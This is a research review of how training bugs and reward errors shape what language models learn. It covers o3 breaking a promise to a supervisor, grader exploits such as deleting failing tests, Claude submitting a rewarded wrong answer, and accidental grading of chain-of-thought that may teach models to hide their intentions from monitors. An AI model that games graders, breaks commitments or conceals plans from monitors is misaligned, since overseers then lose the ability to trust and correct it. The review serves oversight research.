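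The same method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

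In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty earned reward, and much less honest when it believed that dishonesty did. An ordinary honesty test could have made the late version look like the better model.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy. Training on exploits can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, at least when the training is deliberate and intensive. The gap changed far less in a second, weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

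The rise during training may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it is a reason for developers to measure this tendency in their own models.

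### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

No one needs to reward a trait deliberately for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a prediction based on the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, a simple version says that one update changes the trait's frequency in proportion to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of answers with the trait, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the other answers. If 10% of answers speculate about the grader and they earn 0.1 more on average, the value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. If no answers have the trait, the value is zero. For rare traits, the value nearly equals the frequency times the extra reward, the product that predicted the damage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

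The reward function stayed the same throughout the experiments and did not mention the trait. The researchers varied two settings, one of which controlled how the trait correlated with answer quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework by van der Weij and colleagues for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when those pressures favour reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes this behaviour more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough.

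Suppose a run has 10,000 updates, split evenly across its environments. If there are 10 environments, about 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one. If there are 1,000 environments, only about 10 can. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it in both cases.

Working out what the user wants is as general a habit as working out what the grader rewards. The two habits get about the same reward as long as every grader rewards what the user wants, but bugs break the tie. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 environments have a buggy grader that gives a reward of 1 for an exploit, while honest work there gets 0.3 on average. A model that follows the grader then averages 0.014 more reward per environment than one that does the task. This advantage is small, and the effort of thinking about graders could cancel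 it, but it consistently favours working out what the grader rewards.

A model that already seeks reward would probably exploit a bug in the grader more readily than one that learned to do the task, because it may search for what the grader checks and so be more likely to try the exploit. One late version of o3, for example, added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading file checked for it (Højmark et al.). But the model has to discover the bug first. If it believes the grader works as intended, it has no reason to behave differently from an honest model. The o3 experiments gave models their beliefs about graders and did not test whether they would find a real coding error, so it remains an inference that a reward-seeking model would find one.

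### How planted loopholes differ from accidental bugs

Researchers plant loopholes that a model can find within an affordable run, and most accidental loopholes are harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which an attacker searched for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt per task and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Such gaps are common, but a model in training would have to stumble on them or look for them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, undeserved passes on leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

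Many accidental errors also give a policy nothing to exploit. Programs that check mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of right ones. This usually slows learning, though models sometimes find odd ways around the problem. In one experiment, a model started answering in Chinese because the grader was rejecting answers in English. Another checker accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more. A model must nearly solve the problem to exploit this loophole, so it learns little that is harmful.

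Model size may bias the evidence in the other direction. The models in Gupta and Joshi's review rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and none of the training studies covered long tasks in which a model uses tools. In one evaluation of 13 leading models on such tasks, the share of attempts that exploited the grader ranged from zero to 22.3%. Those models were not being trained on the graders, so the figures measure how often they exploited them before any reward had encouraged it.

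## Reported cases in which a bug changed what was learned

Accidental bugs in real projects are more direct evidence of the effects of ordinary coding mistakes than planted loopholes are. However, few public reports explain what a model learned from such a bug, and those often lack details that researchers would have recorded in an experiment, such as the reward curve.

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

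The best-known case comes from an early RLHF project at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. To train the reward model, people chose the best of four continuations. The instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. PPO then trained GPT-2 to maximize

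R = r − β·log(π/ref)

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is the KL penalty.

While reorganizing their code, researchers training GPT-2 introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. Because the text was fluent and consistently explicit, the bug had changed the model's objective rather than reduced its ability. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

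Ziegler and colleagues' account of the signs needs some interpretation. They write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. Read literally, this means both signs were wrong, and in the worked example with four outputs, the best policy would then write only gibberish. But they also write that training still kept the model close to natural language, which requires a working penalty.

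The two statements agree if "the reward" means all of R, including the penalty. Reversing R gives −r + β·log(π/ref), which rewards the model for drifting away from the reference and would lead to gibberish. Reversing the penalty again gives −r − β·log(π/ref), where only the reward model's score has the wrong sign. The "reward flipped" column of the worked example covers this case, in which the best policy writes fluent, obscene text about half the time, or nearly always if the penalty is weaker.

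Other details in the paper support this reading. The team normally adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update whenever the model had drifted too far. If the penalty had been rewarding drift, each increase in β would have made the model drift further and caused another increase. A run had about 2,000 batches, so the text would almost certainly have become incoherent. The paper also prints samples from a run with a correct reward but no penalty, and they begin "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

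The working KL penalty kept the model's language natural but barely limited its subject, so it did little to keep the model away from explicit text. For this task, the team usually aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a policy writes like the reference model but produces only one kind of output, its divergence is log(1/p), where p is the share of that kind in the reference model's output. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's continuations were explicit, a policy that wrote only those would have a divergence of 9.2 nats, which is within the target.

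Ziegler and colleagues do not describe the training curves. The quantity that the faulty code maximized presumably rose, as it would in a healthy run. But the reward model's own score must have fallen well below zero, because the team had scaled it to average zero on the reference model's text. Anyone who checked a plot of that score during the night would have seen the fault.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, suggests copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. Any of the people rating outputs could then have stopped the run. This suggestion makes sense only if raters saw the explicit text during training. If so, they noticed the effects of the bug at the time but had no way to act on them.

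The same project produced a failure that involved no bug. In a summarization task, the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles came straight from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, although the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The coding error had an extreme effect that was obvious to anyone who read the output, but this milder problem remained in the published models because the researchers did not detect it in time to correct it.

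### The debate over reversed objectives

The GPT-2 case prompted the 2020 forum thread about reversed signs in much more capable AI. The commenter who expected such a system simply to fail to learn put the chance that it would kill everyone before people noticed a problem at under one in a million, and would have gone lower but for a general distrust of very small probabilities. The commenter also argued that people would switch the system off, as OpenAI had done. But OpenAI did not switch GPT-2 off during the run, because nobody on the team knew about the problem until the run ended.

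Another commenter replied that the error had already happened in an important system at a major AI company, and that more care might make it ten times less likely in future, but not a million times. They also thought checking for sign errors would take little effort compared with the rest of AI safety, so it was worth doing even if the chance of such a bad outcome was small.

The two disagreed less than these statements suggest. The sceptic expected sign errors to happen again but not to affect the world much, and the worried commenter agreed that people would probably catch one in time. The sceptic objected to a campaign about sign errors mainly because it might make machine-learning researchers take other warnings about AI less seriously.

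The sceptic accepted that the error was possible in a system that already had extensive knowledge of the world when it received its goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Today's language models are built in roughly that way, and so was GPT-2. GPT-2 could already write fluent explicit text when the bug reversed its reward, so training only had to make such text more frequent.

The resemblance is incomplete. The sceptic imagined a system that carries out a written goal literally. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour over many updates, which gives people time to see bad outputs before they become the norm.

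More capable models do not seem less prone to having their preferences reversed. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of pairs brought the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful pairs then moved the representations of harmful answers to the side that receives a positive score.

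A bug could produce similar data, for instance by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in one file. But the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful pairs alone, while a bug would usually leave the swapped pairs mixed with many more correct ones. The experiment makes an accidental reversal plausible in a modern reward model, though the correct pairs might well prevent it.

The argument that people would notice has held up better. A reversed reward favours bad outputs during training itself, so a model that hid its intentions by behaving well would get less reward, and training would discourage the pretence. This counts against a thread participant's worry that a reversed system might pretend to be friendly during training and turn on people after its release. It applies only to behaviour that the faulty reward scores.

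Catching a bug also requires people to look at the outputs. Training usually continues through the night because idle hardware is expensive. One commenter noted that a very fast run could go wrong while the only person watching was out of the room. A modern run may combine many tasks, each with its own grader. If one grader in a thousand gave rewards with the wrong sign, the average reward would look normal, and someone who read 100 outputs chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing any from the faulty task.

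Another argument in the thread was that a reversed sign leads to the worst possible outcome only if everything else works nearly perfectly. To produce the opposite of what people value, the system would first need an accurate model of what they value. The GPT-2 case fits this argument. Ziegler and colleagues call the output "maximally bad", but it was maximally bad only under their rating instructions, which singled out explicit text for low ratings. If a company's instructions tell raters to give the lowest rating to helping someone build a weapon, a sign error would train the model to help.

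The worried commenter was right that a sign error could get past the staff of a leading AI company. But one known case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar runs there were or how many sign errors people fixed within minutes. The probabilities in the thread were guesses. One participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the sceptic's argument.

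### A study of deception with missing text

Coding problems may also have affected a prominent finding about deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. The paper presented this as an unintended effect that ordinary RLHF can have. In one task, the model received a long story and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. A reward model scored the response.

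Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll reran the code from this work, intending to extend it. They used the version of the experiment with a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that a trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which the team had not known.

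*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes two serious faults found by reading that paper's code closely. The review was written for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

One fault was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, could read 4,096. Fluri and his co-authors used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 86% to 88% of the examples they did not. A policy that guessed on these and answered all the others correctly would be right only about 57% of the time, so honest work could improve its accuracy very little.

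The other fault was that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The review concludes that the policy learned to pick an answer letter and support it with invented facts and quotations.

The team then gave both models the full story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy give its reasons before its answer and made some smaller changes. In a further experiment, they kept the new model and the other changes but put the two faults back.

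| Setup | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, Llama 2 | About 52% before training, about 50% after | Yes |
| Full stories, Llama 3.1 | 49% before training, 72% after | No |
| Both faults restored, Llama 3.1 | Little better than guessing after training | No |

Comparing the last two rows shows that the missing text greatly limited what the policy could learn. It does not show that the missing text caused the original result, because restoring the faults did not make accuracy fall again. The summary in ICLR Blogposts attributes the reward hacking entirely to the two faults, which contradicts this experiment. The older model or the lack of reasoning before the answer probably also contributed. The team did not test these separately, partly because each run took eight GPUs about three days.

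The result also depends on the review's definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. A policy that learned to argue more persuasively while still guessing would not meet this definition, even though it would earn reward without doing the task.

The original team disputes that these were bugs. It replied that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents, and that earlier research on supervising AI had done something similar. It added that popular training libraries often cut off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on them. The team still regards its experiment as an example of unintended deception, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as one.

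Fluri and his co-authors reply that judges in the earlier research had other help deciding which arguments were correct. They also point out that the paper mentioned neither the missing story nor the shortened texts, even though both affect how realistic the experiment was.

If the original team withheld the story deliberately, that part of the problem was misspecification rather than a bug. Losing the story through a coding error would have given the policy the same incentives, since training would still have rewarded arguments for how they sounded. The severe shortening looks more like a mistake, because it left the policy unable to answer most questions, whatever the reward.

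An appendix to the original study gives more evidence that the reward was responsible. The policy had become more persuasive when its reward depended on persuasion. When the researchers instead rewarded it only for correct answers, correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, people often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

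The study's programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Fluri and his co-authors suspect that this limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check, but they did not train a model without the limit. They also did not repeat any of the tests with human judges. The original finding that people were misled may therefore be correct for those models, but it is much weaker evidence about RLHF with complete inputs.

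If the faults were accidental, they damaged oversight as well as changing behaviour. Other researchers had cited the study as a natural example of misalignment, and the faults probably made RLHF look more dangerous than it was in this task. Bugs can therefore distort safety research by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one.

### Lives and points in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer searches underground rooms for keys and treasure. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained agents that far outscored earlier ones. While doing so, the researchers ran into two bugs in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games.

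One of their agents learned to let the explorer die to get past a hazard or return quickly to the entrance of a room, since losing a life cost no points. This habit came from the rules of the game, not from a bug. But in the Arcade Learning Environment, unlike in the original game, an explorer on the last life could not move on to the next level. The agent often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there.

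The bug therefore made a sensible shortcut block the agent's progress, which is a capability loss. Later levels offer more points, so the agent could in principle have learned from the reward to save a life, but an agent that seldom reaches those levels has little chance to learn this. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided the bug by ending each episode at the first death, and their agent then averaged 97,728 points.

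The other bug appeared when the score passed 1 million. The counter rolled over, and the software treated this as a reward of −1 million. No earlier agent had come close to that score. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed the bug so that they could compare their agents fairly with the human record of 1.2 million. Their best agents then averaged 1,731,645 points.

They do not describe an agent that trained with this bug and scored that high, so the bug's effect has to be inferred. An agent that earned 1.73 million points would have received credit for only about 0.73 million. It would have received more credit by collecting 990,000 points and then waiting somewhere safe until the game ended. Successful training could therefore have produced an expert player that deliberately stopped scoring just below a million. Its learning curve would have risen and then levelled off, as if the game had become too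 hard.

This would also have depended on how the code processed rewards. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as many Atari programs do, would have reduced the million-point penalty to one point. Ecoffet and colleagues rescaled rewards for these agents without clipping them, so the penalty would have stayed very large. The score bug is a real example of a wrong reward that became important only because agents improved.

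### A wrong answer in Claude's training

An error in an answer key had a much narrower effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, one training problem asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but because of the error, the model got a higher reward for answering 48.

In a transcript from training, the model calculates several times that the area is 24 but keeps answering 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", switches between the two answers, and finally submits 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and often saw it on problems with wrong labels.

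The company's researchers also traced the answer inside the model to a feature, a pattern of activity associated with saying "48", that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A separate tool for describing internal activity produced the explanation that 48 was the standard answer to a classic problem. Both findings suggest that the model had memorized the rewarded answer. Anthropic does not give a reward curve, but 48 was labeled correct, so learning the mistake would have raised the training score.

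The model could still solve the problem, since it kept reaching the right answer, and nothing in the transcript shows that it had acquired a general preference for wrong answers. This fits the theory that a model trained with an error in the answer key learns that particular mistake, while the rest of its learning stays mostly intact. The case is still worrying on a small scale, because the model submitted the rewarded answer even though its own reasoning contradicted it.

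Anthropic noticed the behaviour because the reasoning in these transcripts seemed distressed, and it was looking for signs that training might affect the model's welfare. It did not see such distress in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it often outside training. This search would have missed a model that memorized the wrong answer without visible conflict.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also covers answer thrashing. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an outside summary, the behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. These figures cover visible wavering, so they do not measure how many labels were wrong or how many wrong answers the model learned to give without wavering.

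### How cases become public

These reports show that an accidental bug can change what a model learns, but they do not show how often this happens. The GPT-2 run is the clearest example because the model competently did the opposite of its task and the researchers identified the cause. In the misleading-humans study, the change of model makes the cause less certain, and the original team disputes that there was a bug. The score overflow in Montezuma's Revenge is a real bug, but nobody observed its effect on training.

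Counting published cases would be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 bugs get into training runs, and that 990 only weaken the model while 10 change what it pursues. If people publish 1% of the ordinary cases, where the model is only weaker, and half of the stranger cases, where its objective changes, there will be about 10 reports of the first kind and 5 of the second. About a third of the published cases will then involve a changed objective, although only 1% of the bugs had that effect.

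The published record can also make bugs that change objectives look rarer than they are. If the 10 such bugs are so hard to notice that nobody reports any of them, they will appear not to exist. This is a serious possibility because people usually found the known cases through an obvious oddity. GPT-2 wrote only explicit text, the story-reading models nearly always gave the same letter, and Claude argued with itself about a triangle. People would have much less reason to search the code if a model became slightly more flattering or less careful.

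Publication also depends on developers. Companies sometimes report their own mistakes, such as accidentally letting graders see models' reasoning, but they could also fix a bug and say nothing. Outsiders found the missing stories only because the original team had released its code and another team wanted to build on it. Most companies keep the training code for their leading models private, so outside researchers cannot check it in the same way.

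## Reported cases in which training code saw the model's reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they accidentally exposed a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, to some of their graders. Models use this text to work through hard problems, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a coding agent a half-finished program and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A second model read the agent's reasoning along with its actions and final outputs, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

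This kind of monitor works only if the agent writes down what it intends to do, and a grader that has access to the reasoning can discourage that. The table shows the rewards two hypothetical graders would give a coding agent.

| What the agent does | Grader sees only the code | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the broken function | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the failing test and mentions this in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
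| Deletes the failing test without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

The grader that sees only the code is easy to fool, but it gives the agent no reason to stop mentioning the cheat in its reasoning. If the other grader, which also sees the reasoning, catches the cheat only when the agent admits it, an agent that can't fix the function can recover its reward by cheating without admitting it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's experimental finding that training a model's reasoning to meet specific criteria does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause the model to hide its intent.

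Both companies therefore try not to train on the reasoning. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on it, and in December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. A grader that sees the reasoning is a bug at these companies, because the problem would go away if the code worked as intended. The bug is also silent, because reward code usually runs normally when it receives extra text.

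Oversight damage can occur without any change in the model's scores or actions. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its tasks, and a monitor catches nine cheats in ten because the model usually states its plan. The developers measure a cheating rate of 0.9%. If a training bug then teaches the model to leave out the plan, the monitor might catch only three in ten, and the measured rate would fall to 0.3%. The model would appear more honest, but it would be as capable as before and cheat just as often, so the bug would have caused neither a capability loss nor an objective shift.

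### Errors in Claude's training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the larger of the company's errors. A technical error let the reward code in some training environments see the model's reasoning. It affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the graders included preference models, a type of reward model.

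The same error had gone unnoticed during the training of at least two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the reward took account of the reasoning in less than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The error matters more for such requests, because a model deciding how to answer them is likely to write reasoning that a grader would dislike. The affected episodes also came disproportionately from late in training, when fewer updates remained that might have undone their effect.

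In the April report, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but says the same standard of work would not be rigorous enough for more capable models. It judges the overall risk from the model's misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic does not know whether the error that exposed the model's reasoning to training code had a significant effect, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

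Anthropic is relatively calm partly because it never relied on the reasoning text to be complete. It has little confidence that any leading model fully and accurately describes how it thinks. It relies on the weaker claim that a model cannot do long, step-by-step reasoning about a subject it leaves out of its reasoning text, because each step builds on text the model has already written. An elaborate plot should therefore leave traces. Doing a task slightly worse on purpose may not need such steps, and Anthropic accepts that this kind of sabotage could leave nothing in the text.

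### Tests of the affected models

Anthropic reports that it tested Opus 4.6 for hidden codes in its reasoning, such as a choice between bullets and numbers that stored a result for later use. It trained two copies of the base model, the version that exists before reinforcement learning, on 11,000 mathematics transcripts. One copy learned from the original reasoning and the other from a different model's paraphrase, which would have erased most such codes. The two did about equally well on competition problems, so the original wording probably held no hidden information that mattered. Mythos Preview passed a similar test.

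However, a paraphrase test can't detect omissions. If a model has learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, the paraphrase will lack them too.

SHADE-Arena, a more relevant test, gives the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for previous models.

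One would expect these changes if graders had taught the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning. But Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, and results on other tests were mixed. On a second test with secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setup. When researchers gave the models a password and told them never to reveal it, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping it secret.

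In February, before reporting the larger error, Anthropic suggested two other reasons why its newer models did not reliably mention side tasks. Early in training, the models learn from reasoning that previous Claude models wrote, so they can inherit those models' habits. They also sometimes write reasoning-like text in their answers, which graders are supposed to see, so training pressure on the answers could affect how the models reason in private.

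Later models provide a rough check on whether exposure to graders was the main cause of stealth. The error also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of Claude Opus 4.7, according to its system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports accidental supervision of the reasoning in roughly 0.1% of episodes. The two Opus models had similar success rates on SHADE-Arena, both well below Mythos Preview's. If exposure were the main cause, Opus 4.7 should have been about as stealthy as Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 less stealthy.

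That comparison is only mildly reassuring. Mythos Preview is more capable than either Opus model, which may explain its better results. Opus 4.8 may also have picked up habits from the reasoning of models that had much more exposure. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with the error and once without.

### Whether the graders used the reasoning

A grader can have access to a model's reasoning without using it to set the score. In an online discussion of Anthropic's error, one commenter argued that the error was sloppy but should have had no effect for this reason. The commenter said that the affected tasks had verifiable results, so the reward should have depended on whether Claude completed the task, not on its reasoning. The commenter accepted that the error would have mattered in training on honesty, where the model's thoughts bear directly on whether it is lying.

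The reply was that the reasoning probably did matter. Developers often give a model that grades transcripts general rules of good conduct, and a grader with such rules would mark down a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader told to judge only whether the task was complete might penalize a model that said it was going to cheat.

Both arguments are right about some graders. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the correct total will give the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. A preference model's score can depend on anything in the text it receives. Anthropic confirms that preference models were among the graders in some cases but has not published how many. If they scored a tenth of the affected episodes, that would be 0.8% of the training run.

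A language model used as a grader may also reward reasoning for its tone. Anthropic tested its system for monitoring training on reward hacks, including one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. If such a grader also reads the reasoning, it could lower the reward when the model expresses doubt there. The model might then learn to write confident reasoning even without grounds for confidence, and readers would lose a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

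### The error in GPT-5.4's training

OpenAI's graders were language models that read transcripts, so OpenAI could not use the defence that they were simple programs. OpenAI sent an early draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and added answers to the group's most important questions. Redwood's response, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the affected models. "CoT" stands for chain of thought and "RL" for reinforcement learning.

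OpenAI found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored about 1.5% of trajectories, the records of individual attempts at a task. It is unclear whether this is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only one part of it. Redwood Research assumes it is a share of all of it, which is the more worrying reading.

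| Model | Share of training in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Less than 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, larger error | About 8%, according to Redwood Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | About 1.5% |

These shares are a poor measure of the damage because they leave out how much the reasoning changed each grader's scores. To measure this, OpenAI compared the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured effect.

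OpenAI's other evidence came from tests of the trained models. The tests produce a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. The rerun is stronger evidence, because a score can stay level during training when two opposite influences cancel out. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

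Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the error did no important damage. Before the investigation, a large effect on the graders or the models was a real possibility, and it would have shown up.

### How weak pressure could still matter

The remaining concern is an effect too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect but large enough to matter over a very long training run. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If two such graders without access disagree on, say, 3% of transcripts, access to the reasoning could change the verdict on another 1% without anyone being able to tell.

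Redwood's main example uses an even smaller effect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power. The grader gives those trajectories a worse reward and treats all the others normally. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. Nothing else in its reasoning changes, so its monitorability score stays the same, and the model may still have the goal.

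The share of all trajectories that would receive this penalty is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 15 in a million. The review prints the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of affected trajectories, and one of the review's footnotes does use 1%.

A rate of fifteen in a million can still mean many penalties. The review guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the trajectories with penalties would contain about 150 million. If each trajectory were 10,000 tokens long, training would have penalized the model for such an admission about 15,000 times.

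The Price equation from the work on trait hitchhiking implies that this pressure shrinks a rare habit by about the same fraction per update whether the model makes the admission once in a hundred answers or once in a thousand.

Suppose a grader that always saw the reasoning would cut the frequency of admissions by 10% per update. If the grader sees the reasoning in only 1.5% of trajectories, the average penalty is 1.5% as large, and the frequency falls by 0.15% per update. The table shows what would happen to an admission that initially appears in 0.1% of answers.

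| Updates | Share of the original frequency that remains | Expected admissions in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 86% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 0.1 |

Training would remove nearly every admission over 3,000 updates, but an experiment that stopped after 100 would show almost no change. The speed in this example is invented, and real training is less regular. Most batches would not contain an admission that the grader could see, and the habit would be harder to train away if writing down the goal helped the model with its tasks.

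Redwood Research uses a similar rule of thumb for graders that react slightly to many transcripts. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in reward as everything else combined, training on a given number of trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on one ten-thousandth as many with a grader that judged only the reasoning. For small steps, this follows from the policy gradient, in which the size of an update is proportional to the advantage. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the rule but adds that the companies' own researchers probably know much more.

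OpenAI had anticipated the objection. It ran several experiments in which graders put pressure on particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and the features did not change much. All but one put more samples under pressure than the training of any released model had. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the features OpenAI tested. But training may change some features faster than others, and a rare admission of a bad goal might disappear much sooner than a general style of writing would change. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with features like these rare admissions.

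Scale is the hardest part of the argument to check from outside. According to the review, the run was plausibly so large that even the tiny share under pressure exceeded the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. That assessment used the product that was ten times too high. The corrected figure weakens the point considerably but does not refute it, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as a commercial secret.

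### Redwood's verdict

Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error raised about releasing the affected models. It sees perhaps a 3% chance that the error made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts. Both figures are the reviewer's personal judgements, and readers who trust OpenAI more or less could reasonably choose others.

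In the review's assessment, the strength of OpenAI's case depends on how much the reader trusts the company. The case looks very reasonable if OpenAI's unpublished information supports its conclusions, somewhat worse if the reader ignores claims that come without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if the reader assumes that the company chose its evidence to persuade. For example, OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the scenario with the power-seeking goal was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know that such admissions were not occurring once in a thousand attempts. It would help outsiders to know the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, compared with the normal variation in reward, but this number is missing.

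Even in the bad scenario, a model that had stopped mentioning its goals in general would probably still reveal a particular harmful act while planning it, since training had not pushed it to hide such plans. A monitor could then stop the act about as well as before, but the developers would lose the chance to learn in advance that the model had a harmful goal.

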